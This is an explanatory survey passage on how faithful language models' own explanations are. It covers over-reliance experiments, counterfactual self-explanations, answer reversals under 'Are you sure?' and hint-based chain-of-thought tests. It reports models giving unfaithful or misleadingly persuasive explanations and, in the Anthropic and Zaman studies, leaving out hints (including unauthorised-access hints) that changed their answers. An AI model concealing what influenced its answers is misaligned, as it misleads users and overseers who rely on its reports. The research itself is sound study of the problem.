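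*LLMCheckup* (Wang, Anikina and colleagues, 2024) moved closer to a self-explaining model. In this system, the same language model interprets the request, performs the task and explains its own output. The model translates a request for reasons into a command such as "filter id 26 and rationalize", and the "rationalize" operation prompts it to write a free-text explanation. Other commands compute attribution scores from the model's weights. A user can see both a self-explanation and a set of scores for the same answer, but if they conflict, the system can't determine which is wrong. The best model correctly translated 88.24% of 119 test requests into commands. Wang and colleagues left a user study for future work.

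An ordinary chatbot has no command step, so it writes its reply to a follow-up question directly. This makes it more flexible, but without the guarantee that anything was computed.

| Follow-up | TalkToModel | A model answering directly |
|---|---|---|
| "What if BMI were 10 higher?" | Runs the classifier on the changed records | Writes what it would answer, without a separate run |
| "Which features mattered most?" | Computes scores by a fixed rule | Names features in a sentence |
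| "Can you say more about that?" | Often fails | Elaborates at any length |

The last row reflects one of the few kinds of request that defeated TalkToModel in the user study.

### Does conversation improve understanding?

A language model can also choose the tools and put their results into its own words. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared this arrangement with simpler ones in an experiment with 306 participants. Each participant judged ten loan applications, described by 11 features such as income and credit history. They first decided alone, then saw the advice of a separate loan model, which was right 70% of the time, and could change their decision.

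One group saw only the advice. A second could also use a dashboard with five explanation methods, including SHAP and the smallest change that would flip the prediction. A third used the same methods through a scripted conversation with buttons. The fourth group's script also mentioned the features that participants had given as reasons for their own decisions. The fifth group could type any question to GPT-4, which ran the methods and explained the results.

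| Condition | Agreed with the advice | Kept a right answer against wrong advice | Left a wrong answer for right advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 74% | 57% | 35% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 86% | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| Scripted conversation | 89% | 23% | 60% | 67% |
| Script using own reasons | 85% | 26% | 52% | 64% |
| GPT-4 conversation | 89% | 11% | 48% | 63% |

Every kind of explanation made people more likely to give up a right answer when the advice was wrong. The effect was strongest with GPT-4, and significantly stronger than with the dashboard. The differences in final accuracy were not significant. A participant who accepted all the advice would have scored 70%, above every group's average, so heavier reliance didn't lower scores in this task, but it did remove most of the participants' chance to catch the loan model's mistakes.

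He and colleagues report that people understood the system slightly better with conversation than with the dashboard, but their test found no significant difference in how well people felt they understood it. On an objective measure, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other groups with explanations, although it spent the longest on the study, averaging 62 minutes compared with 34 for the dashboard group.

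That measure compared the three features that participants named as reasons for their own decisions with the SHAP ranking for the loan model, so someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would score badly. But the GPT-4 group agreed with the advice 89% of the time, so disagreement can't explain much of its low score. Participants in that group seem to have accepted the conclusions without taking in the reasons.

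He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. The experiment didn't measure this illusion directly, and it can't separate the effect of the prose's persuasiveness from the effect of errors GPT-4 may have made in reporting the results. But it shows that connecting a chatbot to real explanation tools isn't enough to prevent over-reliance.

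### "What would change your answer?"

This question asks for a counterfactual, and it suits Miller's account well because it names the difference between the actual answer and a foil. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) calls the model's reply a self-generated counterfactual explanation. If f(x) is the model's answer to the input x, and y′ is the other answer, the ideal reply is the input x′ that

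minimises d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′,

where d measures how much has changed. A reply is valid if the model really does answer y′ when it receives x′, and minimal if no smaller change would have done.

A model might reject a loan applicant with a monthly income of $3,000 but accept the same person at $4,100. If its explanation is that $4,000 would have been enough, the applicant may work towards a target that leads to another rejection. If its explanation is that $50,000 would have been enough, that is valid but gives the applicant almost no information.

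*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models face a trade-off between validity and minimality and can't reliably achieve both. By default, they proposed changes so large that validity was trivial. Finding the boundary requires a model to predict its own answer to inputs it hasn't received. The models didn't attempt this unprompted, and explicitly telling them to do so didn't significantly improve the results.

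*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports more encouraging results for larger models. They more often proposed edits that changed their own decisions, and their edits increasingly targeted the evidence that people had marked as important. However, a drastic edit can also change a decision, so this measure doesn't by itself show that a model can locate its decision boundary. Prompts that guided the edits with rationales made them smaller and closer to human judgment but less likely to change the decision. Users would probably still find these edits more convincing.

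Instead of asking a model how it would respond to a changed input, a user can submit that input, preferably in a new chat. In an example from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, GPT-5.2 considered a car that would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When a separate prompt swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. If the second question had followed in the same chat, the prompt would have included the stated principle, and the model might have followed it for consistency. The user might then have wrongly concluded that the principle had determined the first answer.

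In that study, 5.8% to 15.1% of the self-explanations from ten models led all five predictor models to make the wrong prediction about a changed case. A user who relies on the explanation instead of trying the changed case would probably make some of the same mistakes.

### "Are you sure?"

An objection changes the purpose of the reply. Miller takes the example "The water is hot because the central heating is on" from the psychologists Antaki and Leudar. A listener who already knows that the water is hot hears an explanation, while one who doubts it hears an argument that the water must be hot. Asking a model whether it is sure likewise pushes the model to defend or withdraw its answer, and reporting how it reached that answer becomes secondary.

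When a user asks "Are you sure?", the snowballing experiments described earlier suggest that a model may defend its answer because the answer is already in the text. But the question may also lead the model to change its answer, since in human conversation "Are you sure?" often comes before a correction. Training on people's ratings may make this change more likely if raters prefer replies that agree with them.

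A change of answer is therefore weak evidence that the first answer was wrong. Consider 100 yes-or-no questions of which the model gets 80 right. The user asks "Are you sure?" after each one, and the model reverses half of its wrong answers but only a quarter of its right ones. It corrects 10 mistakes and makes 20 new ones, so its accuracy falls to 70%, even though it reversed wrong answers at twice the rate. In general, if p is the initial accuracy, b the share of right answers that the model reverses and c the share of wrong answers that it reverses, asking helps only when

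c / b > p / (1 − p).

The ratio must exceed 4 at 80% accuracy and 19 at 95%, so a more accurate model has to be more selective in its reversals.

When a model reverses its answer, its justification changes too. The model may write that it overlooked a word in the premise. That could be true, but the user's question also helped cause the new answer, and a faithful explanation would mention it. A researcher could estimate the question's effect by comparing three continuations of the same chat: "Are you sure?", a neutral request to answer again, and an objection that contains a relevant fact. Reversals after the neutral request would reflect randomness, and any additional reversals after "Are you sure?" would reflect pressure. A reversal in response to the relevant fact may be good reasoning.

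Users can reduce the pressure by checking a specific claim in a new chat, as Zhang and colleagues did, so that the prompt contains neither the earlier answer nor any sign of doubt.

### Adapting an explanation to its audience

A user can also ask for a shorter or simpler version of an explanation. *Situated Natural Language Explanations* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an online shop that recommends a helmet to someone searching for a bike. "A helmet makes riding bicycles safer" may be enough for a customer in a hurry, while a careful customer may want to know about local laws.

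They wrote 68 prompt templates for a "busy" or a "detailed" audience and tested them on 1,000 commonsense questions from CoS-E. Some templates described the audience, and others asked directly for a short or a detailed explanation. GPT-3.5 and Cohere's Command model adapted their explanations under almost every style of prompt, whereas Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and the smaller Pythia did so under only a few. All of these models are now old.

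The evaluation was automatic. The researchers had another language model, RoBERTa, fill in "yes" or "no" after a question about whether an explanation was convincing, and used this to score it. They did not have busy or careful readers judge the results. As in the GPT-3 experiment described earlier, the prompts also included the correct answer.

Adapting an explanation to the listener needn't make it less faithful. The people who explained George's assault gave different causes to different listeners, and all of those causes could have been real. For the park pair, a model might tell a child that someone is in the park and tell a developer that "nobody" strongly raised the probability of "contradiction", and both could be accurate parts of one account. But if the model tells a worried user that it ignored a certain word and tells a developer that the word was decisive, at least one explanation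 is false. A user who sees only one of them can't notice the conflict.

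## What non-expert readers gain and how they are misled

Explanations in ordinary language are attractive because almost anyone can read and understand them. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) surveys ways of explaining a network after training and reports a common concern that many of these methods are hard to understand without specialised knowledge.

For the park pair, a reader needs no training to understand the explanation "A woman is a person, so the park is not empty." An attribution method might instead give "nobody" a score of 0.61 and "woman" a score of −0.12 (both scores are invented). To use these scores, the reader has to know what they measure and whether a negative score counts against the label. Reading a diagram of the parts of the network that respond to "nobody" takes far more training.

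But the accessibility claim covers only what the explanation means. Someone who reads the remark about the woman learns why the two sentences contradict each other. They also learn something about the network only if the explanation is faithful. The survey ranks explanation methods by how abstract they are. A written sentence is more abstract than highlighting because it can use any concept, while highlighting can only mark words in the input. More abstract explanations are typically easier to understand but may reflect the model's behaviour less accurately, and the survey treats this trade-off as unavoidable.

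Wording matters too, because not every sentence is easy to interpret. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, give an example in which a model rates a 22-year-old woman who wants a car loan as a good credit risk. These are the SHAP scores:

| Feature | Score |
|---|---|
| Credit amount (3,632 euros) | +0.13 |
| Age (22) | −0.12 |
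| Housing (rent) | −0.04 |
| Purpose (car) | −0.03 |
| Sex (female) | −0.03 |

A positive score pushes towards bad credit risk. The five scores add up to −0.09, which favours the applicant. One way to put this into words is to list the features, starting with the credit amount as the most important one, "with a SHAP contribution of +0.13". A reader who doesn't know the convention would probably think that the amount helped her, when it was the only feature that counted against her. Cedro and Martens prefer a narrative that a lay reader can understand, in which the amount pushed towards bad credit risk but the other four features outweighed it.

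The evidence that people do better with words than with charts is weak. People did better with conversation than with a dashboard in the TalkToModel experiment, but not clearly so in the loan experiment, and the interfaces in both experiments also differed in other ways. A cleaner test would show one group a bar chart of the five credit scores and another group the narrative, then ask both which feature counted against the applicant.

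### Highlighted words can mislead too

It would be unfair to hold explanations written as sentences to a standard that older formats, such as highlighted words, don't meet. Rahimi and Jain (2022), in *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments*, checked whether people can tell real highlighting from fake. They had a network classify ten customer reviews from Amazon and Tripadvisor as positive or negative. They highlighted the five words with the largest gradients in five of the reviews, and random words outside that top five in the rest. They then asked 56 people whether the highlighted words strongly suggested the label.

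On average, participants accepted 4.02 of the five real explanations but rejected only 2.41 of the five fake ones, so they accepted random highlighting about half the time. Rahimi and Jain suspect that people who see a prediction and some highlighted words come up with a link between them.

The survey has weaknesses. The researchers assumed that the network's labels were right, so some participants may have said yes because they agreed with the label. With only five fake explanations, one or two lucky word choices could shift the result a lot. Participants were also judging plausibility, so a careful person would have rejected the real highlighting if the network had relied on an odd word such as "team". Even so, the result is no evidence that people read highlighted words critically.

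Random highlighting is also about the crudest way to fake an explanation. The equivalent for text would be an explanation taken from a different question, which most people would spot at once because it mentions the wrong things. A language model can write a fake explanation that is fluent and on topic, which should be much harder to catch.

### Putting another method's results into words

A language model can also write a readable explanation of a separate method's results instead of explaining itself. MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language* describes one such system, EXPLINGO, which Alexandra Zytek and colleagues at MIT built in 2024. A language model called NARRATOR turns the SHAP scores for a prediction, such as the estimated price of a house, into a paragraph in the style of three to five samples written by a person. A component called GRADER then uses a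 language model to compare the paragraph with the scores and rate its accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency.

The main gain is that the reasons come from a fixed calculation, so NARRATOR only has to report them, though it can still misreport them. Its mistakes are also easy to prove. If its paragraph states that a second floor lowered the price but the SHAP score is positive, the paragraph is wrong. A self-explanation has no table of scores to check it against.

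The researchers also argue that using text means designers don't have to choose which features to put in a chart. This is only partly true, because a paragraph covering 100 features would be as hard to use as a chart with 100 bars. Either the paragraph leaves most of them out or people stop reading.

EXPLINGO also made mistakes, and its language model was more likely to introduce them as the researchers added more rules to control the style. GRADER could mark accurate paragraphs as wrong, which happened when the sample paragraphs contained comparative words such as "larger". GRADER also only checks the paragraph against the SHAP scores. If those scores misrepresent the model, a paragraph that matches them will also mislead the reader.

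Lungu and Trăușan-Matu (2025), in *Explaining Explanations using Large Language Models*, looked more closely at such errors. They asked ChatGPT, Claude and LLaMA to describe SHAP and LIME scores for a network that classifies film reviews, and read the results of 480 runs. The descriptions were generally good when the network had labelled the review correctly. But if several words in a row had high scores, the models often gave the first word's score as the score for the whole phrase.

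Bigger problems appeared when the network was wrong. The language models sometimes detected the error and added their own assessments, and an instruction to stick to the data only partly prevented this. In one case, Claude justified the label the review deserved instead of the one the network had chosen. When the researchers told it the network's label, it changed the label but left most of the explanation the same. This resembles the failure people worry about in self-explanations, because the text supported an answer without describing how the network reached it. Lungu and Trăușan-Matu don't give error rates and didn't test the descriptions on readers.

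They also tried Anchors, a method that lists words that are enough to keep a prediction the same even if the rest of the text changes. The list often included "not", which might come from "not bad" or from "would not watch again". Anchors doesn't show whether a word made the prediction more positive or more negative, so the language models guessed, and their descriptions presented the guesses with confidence.

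A narrative can also add subtler things, such as a sequence. In Cedro and Martens' credit example, the model "starts by looking at" the credit amount, and the applicant's age then pulls the assessment back. SHAP scores are added together and have no order, so they give no evidence that the model considered the amount first. Cedro and Martens recommend a continuous structure and clear causes and effects because these help people understand, but in this example the writer of the narrative added the structure.

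Still, the narrative does mention that the applicant's recorded sex had a small effect. That could alert her, or a regulator, to possible discrimination.

### Relying on an answer because it comes with reasons

A readable explanation often makes people more likely to accept wrong answers as well as right ones, instead of helping them tell the two apart. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 308 American adults. Each person answered eight factual yes-or-no questions with help from an imaginary language model called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta's reply came with or without an explanation, and with or without links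 to three sources.

| Theta's reply | Participants correct when Theta was right | Participants correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| All three | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Without sources, an explanation raised accuracy by 11.0 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when Theta was wrong. The overall effect therefore depends on how often the model is right. If that share is q, the change in a person's accuracy is

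11.0q − 4.6(1 − q),

which is positive whenever q is above about 0.3. When people already have sources, adding an explanation raises accuracy by 6.5 points for right answers and lowers it by 8.7 points for wrong ones, so the explanation helps only if the model is right more than about 57% of the time. These thresholds assume that people would react in the same way to a more accurate model, which the experiment didn't test. But they show how explanations can improve people's average accuracy while making the model's mistakes harder to catch. That may be a good trade for trivia and a bad one for drug doses.

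Participants rated explanations of right and wrong answers almost identically. On a seven-point scale for how well the explanation justified the answer, the averages were 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Explanations also made participants less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, which might have exposed a mistake. When Theta was wrong, 65.3% wanted to ask one if it gave only an answer, compared with 27.6% if it also gave an explanation.

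Sources were more useful because they gave people something to check. However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people were right 37.0% of the time if they had clicked and 24.2% if they hadn't. Part of that gap may be because careful people click more. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which isn't true of every chatbot's links.

Contradictions in the explanations also helped people notice wrong answers. Three of the twelve explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation was contradictory and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. However, only three questions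 had contradictory explanations, and those questions may have been easier for other reasons. If developers make explanations more coherent without making answers more accurate, people may lose one of the few warning signs they notice.

The researchers got these explanations by asking ChatGPT why a given answer was correct, even when it was wrong. They report that the explanations resembled what ChatGPT wrote when simply asked the question. The experiment therefore measures how people react to this kind of text, and the findings would apply equally to explanations written by a second model. Kim and colleagues cite a smaller fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, with 16 people per condition. It also found that explanations increased reliance on wrong answers and that contradictions could reduce it.

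Other results are more favourable to explanations. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far to trust someone or something, with and without explanations from a language model. With explanations, accuracy was 28.97% higher and confidence 24.73% higher. These figures are very uncertain because the study had so few people.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared several kinds of explanation. They gave high school graduates, about 25 for each condition, problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants could follow an explanation but usually couldn't solve the problem. Each saw four right and four wrong answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and earned a small bonus for each correct judgment. The table below shows the share of wrong answers that people accepted,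 calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments for and against an answer help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support such a sharp contrast. The full trace led to as many correct judgments as the two-sided arguments. It raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and acceptance of wrong answers by only about two. Their measure of false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong,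 was highest when people saw no explanation at all, at 47.3%. With about 100 judgments of wrong answers per condition, a difference of five points could easily be chance.

The two-sided arguments still look promising because they were the only format that made people noticeably less likely to accept wrong answers, which matters most when mistakes have serious consequences.

None of this makes people well calibrated. Even in the best conditions, people judged correctly only 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Palod and colleagues also cite Steyvers and colleagues, who found that people overestimate language models' accuracy when they read the models' default explanations.

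### Arguments for wrong answers

People might resist a bad explanation more easily if they already know the subject. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested this with common sense, on which nearly everyone is an expert. They took 100 questions from two datasets, each with the right answer and one wrong answer, and had GPT-4o write arguments for and against each answer. Such arguments add no evidence. For example, a dropped glass will probably break, but one can argue that it might bounce if it lands on a trampoline.

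People then rated how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading one or both arguments. The researchers collected 3,000 ratings and compared them with ratings from an earlier study in which people had seen no arguments. These are the averages for CommonsenseQA:

| Arguments shown | Right answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
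| For | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |
| Against | 3.28 | 1.96 | 1.32 |
| Both | 3.70 | 2.24 | 1.46 |

An argument in favour made wrong answers seem more plausible but right answers less plausible, which nearly halved the gap between them. The second dataset, about social situations, showed a similar pattern, with the gap falling from 1.77 to 1.03. Palta and colleagues suggest that people expect others not to argue for the obvious. A reader who sees an argument that a bedroom is a plausible private place to listen to the radio may therefore start to doubt that answer.

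On average, people still rated right answers above wrong ones in every condition, so the arguments weakened their judgment without reversing it. An argument's length had little to do with its effect.

Seeing both sides didn't help here and left the gap smaller than seeing no arguments did, whereas two-sided arguments seemed to help with the exam problems. People's prior knowledge may explain the difference. They start with a good answer to a commonsense question, and the arguments give them reasons to doubt it. But they have almost nothing to go on when they face a hard physics problem, so an argument against the answer may be the only sign that something is wrong. This is a guess, because the two experiments also differed in their questions, participants and scales.

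GPT-4o was told to write these arguments and was not explaining its own choices. But a self-explaining model that defends a wrong answer puts the reader in much the same position. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) found that more than 200 participants trusted persuasively explained wrong answers almost as much as correctly explained right ones. Younger people, people with less formal education and people who already trusted AI were the most vulnerable.

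### What an expert can catch

Expertise protects people from some bad explanations but not others. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a patient may find a diagnosis convincing because it uses technical terms, while a doctor recognises that the reasoning is flawed or the content is made up. They conclude that researchers should collect and report judgments from experts and lay readers separately. If a study averages the two, an explanation can get a high score because many lay readers found it convincing, even if a few doctors rated it very poorly.

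A doctor reading a model's explanation can only catch reasons that are false or irrelevant. Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia and cites a fever that the patient has. If the model relied on which hospital the scan came from, its explanation is medically sound but unfaithful, and knowing medicine doesn't help the doctor notice.

Knowing about language models protects readers in a different way. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT and asked them to think aloud. Nine believed, at least to some extent, that its replies described how it had reached its answers. Steps or citations gave some of them this impression. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected the idea. One thought that ChatGPT had simply learned to write text that looks like an explanation because people find such text useful.

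These sceptics knew that an explanation might be unfaithful, but they could not have told which ones were. The group was also small, and knowledge didn't cleanly separate the sceptics from the others, because at least one knowledgeable participant treated citations as an explanation of where the answer came from.

### Why readers can't establish faithfulness

Experiments with readers can measure whether people understand an explanation, how much they trust it and whether they make better decisions with it, but not whether it is faithful. As the "nobody" shortcut showed, the same sentence can be faithful when one network produces it and unfaithful when another does. Readers see the same text in both cases, so any ratings or decisions based on that text alone will be the same on average.

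Some experiments come close to this case. Palod and colleagues describe a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw one explanation at a time rated replies with unfaithful explanations as just as trustworthy as replies with genuine ones. The survey by Madsen and colleagues points to a similar problem in the work of Rajani and colleagues, who tested two versions of a separate explainer, only one of which received the predicted answer. Both versions wrote nearly identical explanations, and people used them equally well to work out the model's answer. The explanations were useful to readers, but the explainer may have ignored the prediction it was supposed to explain.

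A researcher can learn more by asking people to predict what the model will do with a changed input, because their predictions can be checked against what it actually does. The next section covers these tests, including some in which other models make the predictions.

### Judging explanations by what people can do with them

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose a further standard, actionability, meaning whether an explanation helps people make better-informed decisions and take effective action. A faithful explanation can fail this standard. For example, a complete list of a network's weights leaves nothing out, but a loan applicant can't do anything with it. They present actionability as an addition to faithfulness, not a replacement, and warn that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon".

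This condition fits awkwardly with another of their suggestions, that people treat self-explanations as arguments to evaluate, not as accurate accounts of the model's reasoning. A model might, for instance, set out the clinical evidence for and against several possible diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. It doesn't seem to matter then whether the model used the evidence itself. If the model mentions a fever and the doctor finds one in the patient's records, the doctor can safely take it into account.

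Both ideas make sense if we distinguish between acting on a claim about the world and acting on a claim about the model. The doctor relies only on the fever, which she can check. But suppose the explanation from a lender's model gives an applicant's income as the reason for her rejection, and she takes a second job before reapplying. She is relying on a claim about the model, and if the real cause was her postcode, she has wasted months. A developer who retrains a model to fix a fault described in its explanation also relies on such a claim, as does a court that asks whether a decision was discriminatory. The condition is right for these cases but too strict for the doctor's.

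A true argument can still mislead the doctor if it is selective. A model that chose pneumonia for a bad reason may list every sign of pneumonia and leave out the signs of heart failure. Asking for evidence on several diagnoses reduces this risk, but someone has to check that the evidence is complete, which a lay reader usually can't do.

The proposal comes from an opinion paper without experiments, but the paper suggests how to test actionability. One group would make decisions with self-explanations, and another with a simpler kind of explanation or none. Researchers would compare the two groups' accuracy, confidence, time and workload, and how often they wrongly overrule the model. For explanations aimed at non-experts, researchers would also check whether people know when to trust the model, when to overrule it and when to ask a human expert.

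It matters that such tests measure what people do, because people can find the explanation of a wrong answer at least as helpful as that of a right one. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate how far each of Theta's replies helped them decide on a final answer, a measure the paper also calls actionability. When replies included an explanation but no sources, participants rated those with right answers 5.14 out of 7 and those with wrong answers 5.32. After seeing the wrong answers with explanations, they gave the wrong answer themselves 82.8% of the time.

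## Tests of whether the explanation matches the decision

Readers can't tell from an explanation's text whether it is faithful, so researchers compare the explanation with what the model does. They can't check it against the model's actual reasons, because nobody can read those reasons from a large network's weights. They can't use a person's explanation as the standard either, since it only shows why a person would give that answer.

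Researchers work out how the model should behave if its explanation is faithful, then check whether it behaves that way. For example, if the explanation for classifying a film review is that the word "great" was necessary, the model shouldn't be able to classify the review once that word is removed.

### Self-consistency checks

In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), Madsen, Chandar and Reddy asked models for explanations that could be checked this way. In their main example, they gave the largest version of Llama 2 a résumé and asked whether the applicant was a good fit for a senior software engineering post. It answered no. They then asked it to edit the résumé, in five words or fewer, so that it would answer yes, and it changed "Bachelor in Biology" to "BSc in CS". When they gave it the edited résumé and the original question in a new chat, it answered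 yes, so the explanation passed.

The new chat is necessary because the first one contains a request for a résumé that would get a yes, and the model might have answered yes there just to comply.

Passing the test shows that Llama 2 correctly predicted the effect of its edit, but not that the biology degree was the main reason for the rejection. If the model would also have accepted a biologist with ten years of programming experience, the missing experience would be an equally good explanation.

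Madsen and colleagues also tested explanations that identify the words necessary for the model's answer. The model either listed these words or blanked them out itself. It then classified the text without them, with "unknown" as an allowed answer. If it still gave its original answer, the explanation failed the test.

They tested five models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on film reviews, two sets of questions about short texts, and an inference task like the park pair. No kind of explanation was faithful for every model and task. For film reviews, the most faithful kind was edited texts for Llama 2, lists of words for Mistral, and blanked-out texts for the larger Falcon model. The largest Llama 2 model's edited texts were faithful only for film reviews, while its lists of words were faithful only for the inference task and one set of questions. Rewording the prompts made little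 difference to that model's results.

These models date from 2023, and none of their explanations gave reasons in sentences. Madsen and colleagues see no grounds for trusting free-form explanations more, since their checks can't test explanations of that kind.

Even when a model passes, it may not need self-knowledge to do so. Almost anyone who reads and writes competently can turn a favourable review into a hostile one and recognise the result as hostile, so a model that imitates people well at both tasks would pass. Madsen and colleagues accept this and would still call the explanation faithful.

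Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) argue in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* that tests of whether an explanation matches the decision measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not whether the explanation matches the model's inner workings. A network could compute its answers and its explanations in separate parts and still produce a matching pair. They also ran several existing tests on the same 11 open models and five tasks. The results differed widely, which suggests that the tests don't all measure the same property.

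Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each input token contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. They don't claim that it measures faithfulness either. CC-SHAP resembles the attribution test that Wiegreffe and colleagues ran on T5.

This objection limits what passing a test can prove, but failing one can still refute an explanation. Suppose a model's explanation is that its answer depends on the word "great". If the answer stays the same without that word, the explanation is false, however the network works inside. The model may still be capable of a faithful explanation, since another prompt might have produced one. Some users mainly care about behaviour. An applicant who wants to know which change would get her hired needs an accurate prediction, even if it reveals little about the network.

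### Hints that models don't mention

Researchers can also add something to the prompt that changes the model's answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with hints that pointed to a particular answer, for instance by making "A" the right choice in every worked example. Parcalabescu and Frank illustrate the test with a question about the value of 3!, which is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. The choices are 3 and 6, and the prompt includes a suggestion that the answer is 3. A model that chooses 6 without the suggestion now writes "3! = 3" and chooses 3, without mentioning the suggestion. The change in its answer shows that the suggestion mattered.

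Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Some hints were harmless, such as a Stanford professor's opinion. Others were potentially harmful, such as a message that the model had unauthorised access to the system, followed by the answer. The models disclosed these less often, at 20% and 29% respectively. The figures cover the reasoning written before the answer, not an explanation written for the user afterwards.

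Claude's reasoning averaged 2,064 tokens when it didn't mention the hint and 1,439 when it did. Question difficulty could explain the difference, because disclosure was also rarer on harder questions, which probably need longer reasoning. The Decoder takes the extra length as a sign that models put considerable effort into misleading justifications, but it doesn't have to come from an attempt to hide the hint.

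The rate depends heavily on what counts as disclosure. Young used a looser test, searching only for words connected with the hint, and found them in about 88% of traces, though these came from different models.

Parcalabescu and Frank object that a model may not recognise the hint as a hint, in which case we shouldn't expect the model to mention it. This affects how we judge the model, since overlooking a hint is different from concealing it. It makes no difference to the user, because the explanation omits an important cause either way.

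### Can reasoning be faithful if it omits the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A short text can't include everything that influenced a network, so an omission doesn't show that the rest is false. They first repeated the usual test with small Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models, giving the hint as a professor's opinion, in the question's metadata, or with black squares that marked the suggested answer. In every setting, at least 80% of the reasoning texts that accompanied a changed answer did not mention the hint.

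They then substituted three dots for each text that had failed. If the answer changed, the text must have contributed to it. More than 20% of the failed texts passed this test in many settings, and 60% did so in one.

Next, they measured how much of the hint's influence passed through the reasoning. Let x be the question without the hint and x_h the question with it. Let c be the reasoning that the model wrote without the hint, and c_h the reasoning that it wrote with the hint but without mentioning it. If p is the probability of the suggested answer, then on average over questions

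direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c),

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

Suppose the suggested answer has a probability of 0.10 without the hint. Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises the probability to 0.30, so the direct effect is 0.20. Leaving out the hint but using the reasoning produced with it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.45, so the indirect effect is 0.35. In this invented example, most of the hint's influence passes through reasoning that never mentions it.

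When the hint was the professor's opinion, the real indirect effects differed clearly from zero for all three small models on all three datasets. The direct effect was generally larger for hints in metadata, and the indirect effect for black squares. In Qwen 3 32B, a larger reasoning model, the reasoning instead lowered the probability of the suggested answer when the hint was in the metadata.

These results are good evidence that the reasoning affects the answer, but they don't show that it explains the answer well. Suppose a professor's opinion leads a model to write three arguments for A, and those arguments lead it to answer A. A reader who sees only the arguments will wrongly think that the model would have chosen A without the professor's opinion.

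*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* distinguishes between causal and explanatory faithfulness. Reasoning is causally faithful if the answer depends on it, and an explanation is explanatorily faithful if it accurately describes how the model decided. The three arguments for A are causally faithful, but they leave out where the decision started. An explanation written after the answer can't be causally faithful, but it could still describe the decision accurately.

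Zaman and Srivastava also suspected that models often leave out a hint because they have little room. They sampled 128 outputs per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k reasoning texts would mention the hint:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

Here n is the number of outputs that followed the hint, c is how many of those mentioned it, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k outputs from n. When the hint was the professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 90% at k = 16, while the two small Llama models stayed below 50%. For the other hints, extra samples hardly helped the small models.

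This is weak evidence for their view. A model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its outputs would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.87^16) of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, but a user normally reads only one output. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the steady rise with k is inconsistent with random mentions, but faithful@k can't fall as k grows, and it would stay nearly flat for any hint that a model almost never mentions.

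The measurements are also rough because they rely on another language model to judge whether each text mentioned the hint. That model found only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. The researchers' conclusions didn't change when they repeated the three-dots test on texts without any hint words, but the faithful@k figures still depend on that model's judgments.

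### Inserted words and the Phi-CCT

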